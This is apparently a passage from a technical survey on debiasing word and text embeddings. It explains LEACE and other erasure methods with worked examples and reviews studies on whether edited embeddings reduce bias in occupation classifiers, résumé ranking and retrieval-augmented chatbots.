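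*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaced the 35 rounds with one projection, along the line between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning one. Linear classifiers did about as badly as after 35 rounds, and words kept more of their original neighbors. The 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores, but most of their effects came after linear classifiers had already failed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore doubt that the extra rounds removed subtler forms of bias.

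### The smallest linear edit

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why a single projection can be enough. They proved that the following three statements are equivalent for a set of vectors X and an attribute Z, such as gender:

- No linear classifier predicts Z from X with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- The average vector is the same for every group.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

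A constant guess is one that ignores the vector, for example "50% female" for every word. The loss can be any convex penalty for wrong predictions, including those usually used to train classifiers. The proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear classifier can't do better on the real vectors than it would if each vector were replaced by its group's average. If the group averages are equal, the classifier then can't distinguish the groups, so it can't beat a constant guess. If they differ, a linear classifier can always do a little better than a constant guess by favoring the group whose average is nearer to the vector.

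Many edits make the averages equal, including the replacement of every vector with zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors, and W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that covaries with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

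r(x) = x − c · [cᵀ Σ⁺ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁺ c]

where c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the group label, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and Σ⁺ is its inverse (or the nearest equivalent if it has none). The numerator is the best linear estimate of a word's gender, so LEACE moves a word further the more strongly its vector predicts gender.

In the occupation example, give "nurse" and "receptionist" the label 1 and "surgeon" and "laborer" the label −1. After neutralizing, the covariances with the label are

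second coordinate: (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4

third coordinate: (1 − 1 − 3 + 3) / 4 = 0

So c = (0, 4, 0). The second and third coordinates do not covary with each other, and the formula simply sets the second one to zero. Only pay is left:

| | Vector after LEACE | Pay squared |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| receptionist | (0, 0, −1) | 1 |
| surgeon | (0, 0, 3) | 9 |
| laborer | (0, 0, −3) | 9 |

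Both groups now have an average of zero. A linear classifier that associates high pay with male becomes more accurate for "surgeon" but less accurate for "laborer", so after training it predicts a 50% chance of male for every word. A nonlinear classifier can use the square of pay. The rule "male if the square is above 4" classifies all four words correctly, and even a small neural network can learn a rule like that.

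The theorem is about loss, which differs from accuracy. The linear rule "male if pay is above 2" gets three of the four words right, but training with a convex loss would not produce this rule, because such a loss also depends on how far off the rule is on "laborer".

LEACE doesn't require hard debiasing first. Applied to the original vectors, it would move "nurse" to (−0.5, 0, 1) and "receptionist" to (0.5, 0, −1). Part of the gender coordinate remains because the difference between those two words does not help a linear classifier separate their group from the other one.

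Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with two earlier methods on BERT vectors of biographies. Only LEACE reduced linear classifiers' accuracy to chance while changing the vectors little, and it was about a hundred times as fast as its closest competitor. The researchers also removed information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to do this, while iterative nullspace projection removed 360 in 20 rounds and still left some of the information.

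### Gender information that should stay

Debiasing can also remove gender distinctions that embeddings should keep. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this with analogies that should survive any debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". For embeddings of newspaper text, the error rate was 9.3% with the original vectors, 27.1% with the best version of hard debiasing, and lower than the original with vectors trained on swapped text. Swapping probably did better than hard debiasing because it changes which words appear near "he" and "she" but keeps the distinction between them.

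Not every link between two male-leaning words should disappear. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of "engineer" and "car", which may be similar for reasons that have little to do with gender. This makes the remaining bias among neighbors hard to interpret, and the goal should not be to reduce it to zero.

According to *GKnow* (2026), factual gender and gender bias are entangled in models' representations, so removing one can damage the other. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) tried to separate them inside a language model, using LEACE to erase stereotypes and adding a condition to protect facts, such as "king" being male. The separation was incomplete. In the five layers it edited, the method erased at least 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also between 62% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender. The model's general performance hardly suffered.

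### Race, combined groups and non-binary gender

Most of these methods start from two groups and word pairs that differ only in gender, but no such pairs exist for race. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried the direction from "whites" to "minorities" and found "parliamentarian" and "lawyer" near one end and "butler" and "footballer" near the other, but they did not try to remove this pattern. One difficulty is that words such as "white" and "black" also refer to colors, so the difference between them is a poor measure of race.

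*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini et al., 2019) extends hard debiasing to several races and religions. It replaces the word pairs with larger sets containing one word for each group, then removes the few directions along which the words within a set differ most. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that covering several groups at once loses some resolution. LEACE also handles any number of groups and removes at most one direction fewer than there are groups, but it needs labeled words. Researchers can label occupations by gender automatically by comparing them with "he" and "she", but they have no equally good way to label them by race.

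Erasing gender and race one after the other can miss a stereotype about a combination of the two. Suppose four groups of equal size have these averages on one coordinate:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| White | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | |

On this coordinate, women and men have the same average, and so do Black and White people. By the theorem, a linear classifier can't detect either attribute from it, and LEACE wouldn't change it when removing either one. The coordinate still separates Black women from White women. Treating the four combinations as one attribute with four values would solve this, but every further attribute multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) also argues that methods that treat one category at a time measure bias incompletely, and proposes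 a way to find the directions for combined groups without additional hand-made word lists.

Non-binary people hardly appear in this research. Hall Maudslay and colleagues call this a limitation of all the methods they compared, including their own, because strict word pairs impose two genders. Neutralizing "nurse" makes it equally close to "he" and "she" but does not account for its distance from "nonbinary" or "xe". A developer could add a third group, but the data for it would be poor. "They" mostly refers to several people, so a direction based on it would mix gender with number, and "xe" is so rare that its vector is unreliable.

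Languages with grammatical gender add another problem, which Bolukbasi and colleagues left for later work. Most nouns in these languages carry a gender marker, including those for tables and bridges, so a program cannot assume that every gendered word is about people.

### Limits of erasure

Recent theory has made the limits of these methods more precise. An important one concerns attributes that correlate with the information a developer wants to keep. In an invented set of biographies, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is an engineer. A score that is 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear erasure has to make these averages equal, for instance by subtracting 0.3 from every woman's score and adding 0.3 to every man's:

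| | Nurses | Engineers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The original score was the same for all nurses, but the edited score reveals the gender of anyone known to be a nurse. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If the attribute and the task are associated, an edit that keeps a linear signal for the task can hide the attribute from linear classifiers in the whole population or within each task group, but not both.

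Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that gender could be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. As a partial fix, they trained each round's classifier on a single profession. He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences within each task group and leaves the overall association in place, so the vectors would still reflect that most nurses are women. They tested LEACE itself on vectors of face photographs from four image models and found that attributes remained detectable within groups in all four. The proof also applies to vectors of text.

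*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition to LEACE that the covariance between the vectors and the task stay unchanged. The paper shows that this does not avoid the conflict, because an attribute associated with the task must then remain detectable within at least one task group. It also notes that a linear classifier makes the same predictions from either method's vectors if developers fully retrain it without regularization, a common way of keeping its weights small.

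Protection against nonlinear classifiers has its own cost. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates the most information that can survive if no classifier of any kind can recover the attribute. For original vectors X, edited vectors Z and an attribute A, the limit is

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information the edited vectors keep about the originals. The right side is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the attribute is known. If the four occupations are equally likely, identifying the one a vector stands for takes 2 bits. The gender group accounts for 1 of those bits, so the edited vectors can keep at most 1 bit. One way to reach this limit is to give "nurse" and "surgeon" the same vector and "receptionist" and "laborer" another. This prevents any classifier from recovering the gender group, but it also prevents applications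 that use the vectors from telling a nurse from a surgeon.

For a vocabulary of 26,000 equally likely words, the same loss would be 1 bit out of almost 15, which is a small fraction. But the formula measures only how many bits are lost, not whether the words that end up with the same vector have similar meanings, which matters a great deal in an application.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can erase an attribute so thoroughly that no nonlinear classifier can recover it without seriously damaging the embeddings, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and a developer would have to break the encryption to remove it. Ordinary embeddings are unlikely to be that extreme, and newer methods protect against practical nonlinear classifiers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness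 in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the attribute gradually and measure how much useful information is lost as they do so. The loss was smaller for vectors from more capable models, which separate different kinds of information better.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives conditions under which nonlinear erasure would be complete. One network maps each vector to a new one that must be statistically independent of the attribute. A second network must rebuild the original from the new vector and the attribute. If both succeed perfectly, the new vector contains no trace of the attribute and keeps everything else. Trained networks will usually meet these conditions only approximately, so a developer would still have to test the result with strong classifiers.

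## Whether edited embeddings make applications fairer

People encounter embeddings through applications, such as programs that sort job candidates or hide abusive comments. To test whether editing an embedding makes an application fairer, researchers build the application once with the original vectors and once with the edited ones, then compare how the two versions treat different groups. With static word embeddings, the gains have mostly been small, and one well-known edit made an application less fair. Editing may help more with text-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, because some search engines and résumé filters rank texts directly by these vectors.

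### Guessing occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues created a test that several later studies reuse. They collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, each opening with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed this sentence and trained classifiers to predict the person's occupation, out of 28, from the remaining text. A recruiter might use such a classifier to find candidates online, so a surgeon misclassified as a nurse could miss a job offer.

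They measured fairness by the gap in true positive rates. For an occupation y,

Gap(y) = P(classifier predicts y | woman with occupation y) − P(classifier predicts y | man with occupation y)

A simple classifier that only checked which words occur in a biography recognized 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but their share of the surgeons it recognized was

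0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 11.6%

A recruiter who relied on this classifier would see a profession that looked even more male than it is. The same pattern held across occupations. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for all three types of classifier in the study. One of the three averaged the static embeddings of the words in a biography.

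Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the text narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but their correlation with the share of women in an occupation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, a neural network could predict gender from the remaining text with 68.2% accuracy. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and the occupation classifier put more weight on "women" without the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that women and men may have different specialties within an occupation, which a biography would have good reason to mention.

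Embeddings made the classifiers more sensitive to gender. When the researchers removed names and swapped the other gender words, the classifier with averaged embeddings changed its prediction for 12.2% of biographies, compared with 5.5% for the one that only checked which words occur. A network trained for this task on text without pronouns also gave a lot of weight to "she" when it was later run on biographies that contained the word, because the vector for "she" is similar to those of words the network had learned to use.

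In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested whether edited vectors work better than deleting words. They trained the same neural network on different versions of GloVe, keeping the vectors fixed. One version used hard debiasing, which removes the gender direction from neutral words only. Another used what they call strong debiasing, which removes it from every word and gives pairs such as "he" and "she" the same vector. They then tested how well a second classifier could predict gender from the network's last layer.

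| Input | Accuracy | Average gap | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gender words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues think this happened because it made gender easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their slight, fairly random gender associations normally obscure the clear signal from words like "she". Hard debiasing removes those associations.

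An invented biography of 20 words shows how this could work. One word is "she", with a value of 0.4 along the gender direction, or "he", with −0.4. The other 19 words vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the average over all 20 words, the pronoun contributes 0.02 or −0.02, while the other words add noise with a standard deviation of

√19 × 0.2 / 20 ≈ 0.044

A rule that calls the subject a woman whenever the average is positive would be right about 68% of the time. Hard debiasing sets the 19 neutral words to zero and leaves the pronoun unchanged, so the same rule would then always be right.

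This may not be the whole explanation. The network could already reveal gender 86% of the time with the original vectors, and hard debiasing raised that by only two percentage points. Prost and colleagues also report only one result for each version, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary if they trained the same network again.

Strong debiasing did help, mostly because it merged the word pairs. When Prost and colleagues removed the gender direction from every word without merging the pairs, the gap was 10.3 points, wider than with the original vectors. Merging the pairs alone reduced it to 8.0. Merging made "he" and "she" the same word to the network, which is nearly the same as deleting the pronouns but keeps the sentences intact. That suits a program that guesses occupations, but a translation program given the same vectors could no longer tell "he" from "she".

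### Whether bias scores predict application bias

Most developers would rather compute a bias score than build and test a whole application. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* counted 34 papers from 2020 onward that used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) or its version for sentences. It also checked whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications.

The researchers tested coreference systems in English and hate-speech detectors in English and Spanish. A coreference system decides which person a pronoun refers to, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." It is biased if it does better on this sentence than on one where the physician is "she". A hate-speech detector is biased if it detects abuse aimed at one group better than abuse aimed at another.

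To vary the level of bias, they made some embeddings less stereotyped and others more so, either by dropping sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text or by adjusting the vectors after training. For each embedding, they compared the WEAT score with the application's gaps in precision (how many of its hits are correct) and recall (how many of the real cases it finds). They trained hundreds of models, covering 32 combinations of task, word list, embedding method and type of gap.

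| Application | Correlation between WEAT and the application's bias |
|---|---|
| Coreference, gender, English | Moderate with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech, gender, English | None overall |
| Hate speech, gender, Spanish | None, or negative |
| Hate speech, migrants, Spanish | None overall, positive in one narrow setting |

The English hate-speech results also depended on how the researchers changed the embeddings. For recall, the correlation was positive when they adjusted the trained vectors and negative when they removed sentences from the training text. Results differed even between unedited embeddings trained on the same tweets. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

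The researchers had to rebuild the word lists for Spanish. An existing translation compared science words such as "ciencia" with arts words such as "escultura", but nearly all the nouns on both lists are grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender have similar vectors, so a score from those lists would have been a poor measure of stereotypes.

The study didn't test hard debiasing, but the researchers expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing an application's behavior, because it leaves most words with the same neighbors. The biography experiment suggests this was too optimistic, because hard debiasing made the application's bias worse.

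Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of measure had covered different biases. For example, one WEAT list compares math with the arts, while the coreference test is about jobs. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings per setting and took the word lists from each application's data. For coreference, the lists contained the job titles in the test sentences and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her".

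| Application | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The ranges cover both embedding methods and three ways of measuring the gap. Matching the lists produced a strong correlation for coreference and almost none for hate speech. Only one of the 12 hate-speech correlations with matched lists was statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance.

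Katô and Miyao suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job title, which is nearly the same association that WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than whether it contains a hateful word.

Even the coreference result is less useful than it looks. Katô and Miyao used the matched lists both to edit the embeddings and to measure them, so their edits moved the words that the coreference test depends on. With the standard lists, the edits targeted other words and may hardly have affected the test, which would also lower the correlation. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a gap of about 10 points between stereotypical and unstereotypical sentences. A developer could therefore use matched lists to compare two embeddings for a coreference system, but not to conclude that either is fair. Making the lists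 also requires the test sentences, so a developer who can make them can run the coreference test instead.

### Toxic comments and three Indian languages

Two other studies edited embeddings specifically to reduce bias and then measured fairness in an application. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* tried to remove gender, racial and religious bias together and fed the vectors to a classifier of toxic comments. The fairness score adds up the differences between the classifier's false-alarm and missed-case rates for each group and its overall rates, so lower is better. The original embedding scored 1.27 for gender, 0.64 for race and 0.37 for religion. None of the five editing methods changed any of these scores by more than 0.05. With the study's own method, the gender score fell to 1.22, while the race and religion scores each rose by 0.02.

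The same method had looked successful on the vectors themselves, where it had the best total bias score of those compared. In an application, a total can hide changes in its parts. For gender, one of the simpler methods raised the false-alarm part of the score by 0.06 and lowered the missed-case part by 0.06, so the total stayed the same. The two kinds of error harm different people, because a false alarm hides someone's harmless comment and a missed case leaves someone else exposed to abuse.

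Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, repeated the biography task in English, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu. They deleted names and pronouns, chose occupations with fairly balanced numbers of women and men, and removed four gender directions from every word's vector. The intrinsic score in this table is the average difference between a neutral word's distances to male and female words.

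| Language | Intrinsic score, before | After | Gap in accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.014 | 0.000 | 7.47 points | 7.45 points |
| Hindi | 0.015 | 0.008 | 6.76 points | 7.76 points |
| Bengali | 0.016 | 0.011 | 7.56 points | 7.52 points |
| Telugu | 0.040 | 0.018 | 7.50 points | 7.28 points |

The intrinsic score fell in every language, by at least 30%. The gap between women and men barely changed in three languages and grew by a full point in Hindi. Accuracy rose for both women and men in all four languages, by more than five points in Telugu. Removing gender information is unlikely to explain such a large gain, so some of these changes may come from retraining the classifier.

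Results were a little better when Bansal and colleagues put two languages into one shared set of vectors and removed gender directions drawn from both. The gap shrank in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of about 0.3 points. The consistency suggests the effect is real, but it is small compared with the gap of about 7.6 points.

Editing one language's gender direction is not enough in such a shared set. Removing the English gender direction changed how far Hindi words leaned along the Hindi gender direction by only about 14%. The application results are less certain for the Indian languages than for English, because Bansal and colleagues had no suitable biographies in these languages and used machine translations of English ones.

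### How a classifier relearns the group

One reason for these weak results is that developers usually compute the edit for a static embedding on single words, while the classifier reads whole biographies. Linear erasure gives two groups of vectors the same average, but this is guaranteed only for the vectors used to compute the edit.

In the earlier example with four occupations, erasure left one coordinate, on which "nurse" has the value 1, "receptionist" −1, "surgeon" 3 and "laborer" −3. The two female-leaning words average zero, and so do the two male-leaning words, so a linear classifier trained on single words with a convex loss would predict a 50% chance of each group for every word. But if 90% of the women's biographies mention "nurse" and 10% mention "receptionist", the women's average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the men's biographies mention "surgeon" and "laborer" equally often, their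 average is zero. A linear classifier trained on biographies can use this difference to predict gender, even though the erasure was perfect for single words.

The classifier will use such differences if they help it reproduce its training labels. In another invented example, a firm received applications from 100 women and 100 men who were equally qualified, and its managers hired 30 of the women and 60 of the men. Half the women and a tenth of the men mention softball. The edited vectors contain no direct sign of gender but still represent softball, which has nothing to do with the job. If the managers ignored softball, their decisions would look like this:

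| | Women hired | Men hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention softball | 15 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 35% |
| Don't mention softball | 15 of 50 | 54 of 90 | 49% |

A classifier trained on these decisions learns to give lower scores to applicants who mention softball. On average, women score 42% and men 48%, a much smaller gap than the one between the managers' rates of 30% and 60%. But if the firm interviews only applicants with the higher score, 90% of the men and 50% of the women get an interview. This 40-point gap is wider than the managers' 30-point gap because a cutoff turns a small difference in scores into a yes or a no.

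Removing softball would help only until the classifier learned to use another hobby, a college or a writing style that differs between the groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues found so many words correlated with gender that deleting them all would not have been feasible.

Biased labels can also distort the fairness measure. True positive rates are informative for biographies because the label is the person's actual occupation. In the hiring example, the label is the managers' decision, so if the classifier rejects a qualified woman whom they turned away, that counts as correct. A classifier could correctly identify the same share of past hires among women as among men and still repeat all the unfair rejections.

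The biography experiments by Prost and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues kept the word vectors fixed. But developers often let training adjust the vectors too, as when they fine-tune a pretrained language model, and this can put back what the edit removed. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) studies fine-tuning with the same kind of biographies.

### Résumés ranked by their vectors

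An employer can screen résumés with a text-embedding model without training a classifier. The system computes one vector for the job description and one for each résumé, then selects the résumés whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the description's. This step doesn't use past hiring decisions, but bias in the vectors may still favor one group.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models, all built on Mistral-7B, an open language model. They took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They headed each résumé with a first name typical of Black women, Black men, White women or White men, always followed by the last name Williams. They checked whether the models selected the groups at equal rates.

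White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men did worst, and in some comparisons the models favored the other group every time. Most of the gender difference was between Black men and Black women, and the models favored the women. Auditing race and gender separately would not have shown this pattern.

A name can affect the selection even if it changes the vector only slightly. On average, résumés from the right occupation had a cosine similarity only 0.0437 higher than those from other occupations, so competing applicants within an occupation probably have very similar scores. The name also has more effect in a short document. Shortening the résumés increased the number of biased outcomes by up to 22.2%.

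The percentages measure how often a difference was statistically significant, not how many applicants would lose an interview. They also depend on how Wilson and Caliskan chose the names. To reflect the US population, they picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. With another way of matching frequencies, most tests could favor Black names. Some of the effect may therefore be a preference for common names. That could still harm Black applicants if their names are rarer in text, but the remedy might be different.

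Wilson and Caliskan did not edit any vectors. The résumés in their audit were identical except for the name, so deleting it would remove the whole difference. Real applicants also mention schools, clubs and career breaks, so deleting names would leave many of the clues that the biography classifiers used. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) point out in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that few laws require audits of résumé-screening systems for discrimination.

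### Documents retrieved for a language model

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A text-embedding model, or embedder, finds the document closest to the question, and a language model reads it and writes the answer. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied how bias passes from the embedder to the answer. They asked questions that either a woman or a man could correctly answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and defined bias as

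b = (share of results about women) − (share of results about men)

A value of −1 means all men, 1 means all women and 0 means equal numbers. The six language models had biases between −0.51 and −0.67 without any documents. The embedder, a small model with 109 million parameters, had a bias of −0.25. Kim and colleagues then retrained it in many ways, rewarding it for retrieving documents about women, and combined 20 of the resulting embedders with each language model. The results followed a straight line:

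R = s · E + L + ε

Here R is the bias of the final answers, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the language model on its own. The sensitivity s is how strongly the answers follow the documents, and ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant documents.

Answers from Llama 405B, the largest of the language models, had a bias of −0.64 with the original embedder and about 0 with an embedder whose own bias was 0.32. On a straight line between these two points, a neutral embedder would still leave the answers at about −0.36. An embedder can therefore offset the bias toward men in a language model almost 4,000 times its size, but it has to favor women to do so.

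Retraining the embedder for gender hardly affected its general usefulness. On a standard set of search tests, the retrained embedders scored between 0.519 and 0.528 for the quality of their first result, and the original scored 0.526. Small changes in the balance of the document collection did not change which embedder worked best.

The right amount of correction depends on the topic and the language model. Kim and colleagues also tested political questions, using positive values for conservative answers. Balanced answers required an embedder bias of 0.04 for Llama 405B, 0.40 for the smallest Llama and 0.53 for a Mistral model. For some other models, the sensitivity was so low that no embedder could balance the answers. A developer therefore has to measure the complete system first and test it again after replacing the language model.

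This bias score measures who appears in the answers, so it can miss stereotyping. A system that named only women as singers and only men as scientists would score 0 if the test asked about singers and scientists equally often. Kim and colleagues tested many kinds of fame together, so a developer who adopted their method would need to check the gender balance within each kind.

### Editing when few learned layers follow

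These studies give some support to the idea that editing works better when the vector feeds directly into the result. In the gender experiment, changes in what the embedder retrieved carried over almost fully to the answers, whereas the effects of editing word embeddings often disappeared in the classifiers that used them. The comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues retrained the embedder on the same kind of question they later tested. They also tried projection, which removes a direction from the vectors as linear erasure does, but retraining better preserved the embedder's usefulness.

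There is also a mathematical reason to expect an advantage. If a system scores a résumé x for a job description q by the product q · x, then

average score of the women = q · (average vector of the women)

The same holds for men. LEACE, the linear erasure method that makes the smallest possible change, gives both groups the same average vector. Women and men then have the same average score for every possible job description, and there is no later layer that could learn to separate them again. (Cosine similarity also divides by the length of each vector, so with cosines the averages are only approximately equal.)

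Equal average scores don't guarantee equal chances of selection, because employers interview only the highest scorers. Suppose five women score 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and five men score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Both groups average 0.50, but the two highest scorers are men.

Erasure can even create unfairness if the groups differ in occupation. In the earlier example, where most of the women and few of the men were nurses, equalizing the averages left female nurses with a score of 0.7 and male nurses with 1.3. An employer who ranked nursing applicants by that score would place every male nurse above every female nurse.

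A developer could avoid this by computing the edit from copies of the same résumés with different names, like those in Wilson and Caliskan's audit. The groups would then differ only in their names, so the edit would not affect occupations. But it would also leave in mentions of the softball team and the women's college, and if the aim is only to remove names, deleting them is simpler and more reliable.

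More selective edits are possible. *Fairness in Embedding-Based Machine Learning Models* (Ge, 2025), a student research project, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each vector as a combination of a few features. One feature separated gendered pairs such as "actor" and "actress". On that feature, "engineer" and "manager" leaned toward the male side. After Ge retrained the embedding model to neutralize chosen words, "engineer" and "nurse" moved close to the middle, while "actress" and "grandma" stayed about where they were. However, the project's tests of actual decisions used census records and a different method, so they don't show whether this edit would make résumé rankings fairer.

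## Whether edited representations make language models fairer

Some search engines rank texts directly by their vectors, but a language model passes its input vectors through dozens of layers before making a prediction. Those layers learn from the same text as the input embedding layer, so they can learn the same associations. Removing gender from the input vectors may therefore change the model's predictions very little. Most recent methods instead edit later parts of the model or train it to answer differently.

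### Why neutral inputs do not make a neutral model

An invented model with only two occupations shows how this happens. Its input vectors are (1, 0) for "nurse" and (0, 1) for "surgeon", and they never change. A later layer uses two learned weights, a₁ and a₂, to predict whether the next pronoun is "she" or "he":

P(she) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)))

In the training text, "nurse" is followed by "she" 90% of the time, and "surgeon" is followed by "she" 10% of the time. Training moves a₁ to about 2.2 and a₂ to about −2.2, so the model gives "she" these same probabilities. The input vectors never contain gender information. They only distinguish the two words, which is enough for the later layer to learn the difference.

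In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) trained language models with up to 500 million parameters on input vectors that carry little or no word meaning. Bochkov drew each token as a small image in a standard font, turned the image into a vector and kept that vector fixed throughout training. The models' training curves were nearly identical to those of the same models with ordinary, trainable embeddings.

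Bochkov also reports that one model with fixed vectors scored 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while its trainable counterpart scored 11.4%. He suggests that trainable embeddings interfere with learning. But guessing would score 25%, so neither model could do the task, and the difference is weak evidence about reasoning. The images also carry some meaning, since related words such as "actor" and "actress" look alike.

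*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) removed even the letter shapes. Each token's input is its number in the vocabulary, written in binary and repeated until it fills the vector. Token 4,000 becomes 0000111110100000. Token 4,001 differs only in the last digit, so the two vectors have a cosine of 0.93 whatever words they stand for. Over three training runs, models with these codes had an average perplexity of 2.36, compared with 2.44 for models with learned vectors, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

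The codes did somewhat worse in larger models. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One had learned input vectors and four had different versions of the binary codes.

| Test | Learned vectors | Binary codes |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
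| PIQA (physical common sense) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |

Learned input vectors are therefore useful, but a model can learn a great deal about how people use words without them. Bochkov did not test these models for stereotypes, and they kept trainable output vectors, which could store associations. Still, a model that correctly predicts the last word of more than 40% of passages has learned which words go together, so it has very likely learned that "she" often follows "nurse". An audit of its input table would miss this, because the cosine between "nurse" and "she" would depend only on their numbers in the vocabulary.

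### Editing the input vectors of a trained model

Editing the input table after training could have more effect than editing it before training, because the later layers have adapted to the old vectors. If those layers rely on the part of the "nurse" vector that points toward "she", removing that part will change the predictions.

Some evidence from older models supports this. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed a small LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, as it trained on English Wikipedia. Information about gender became increasingly concentrated in the input embeddings, so debiasing them could reduce bias in a later task that involved judging how similar two sentences are.

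*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) tested whether BERT drew unjustified conclusions after a similar edit, which removed the "he"-to-"she" direction from its input vectors. For example, "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel", so a model that predicts either is relying on an assumption about the accountant's gender. A related paper by Dev, Li and colleagues, *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2020), reports that such edits reduced unjustified conclusions about gender.

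Other results are less encouraging. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, trained language models further so that words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations, would no longer point toward gendered words. For a neutral word w in a sentence x, and a gendered word a, the method minimizes

(v(a) · E(w, x))² + a penalty for changing the original vectors

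E(w, x) is the vector for w at a chosen layer, and v(a) is the average vector for a at that layer over many sentences. A developer can apply the method to the first layer, the last layer or all of them. *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022) left out the first-layer versions because earlier tests had found no significant effect. One likely reason is that the edited vector still identifies the word, so later layers can add the association back.

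The output vectors can also contain bias. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) trained LSTMs with a penalty on gender in the embeddings. Penalizing both the input and the output vectors worsened the models' predictions much more than penalizing either alone, so the paper reports results only for models with penalized input vectors. It acknowledges that the rest of such a model can still learn bias.

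### Where gender associations sit

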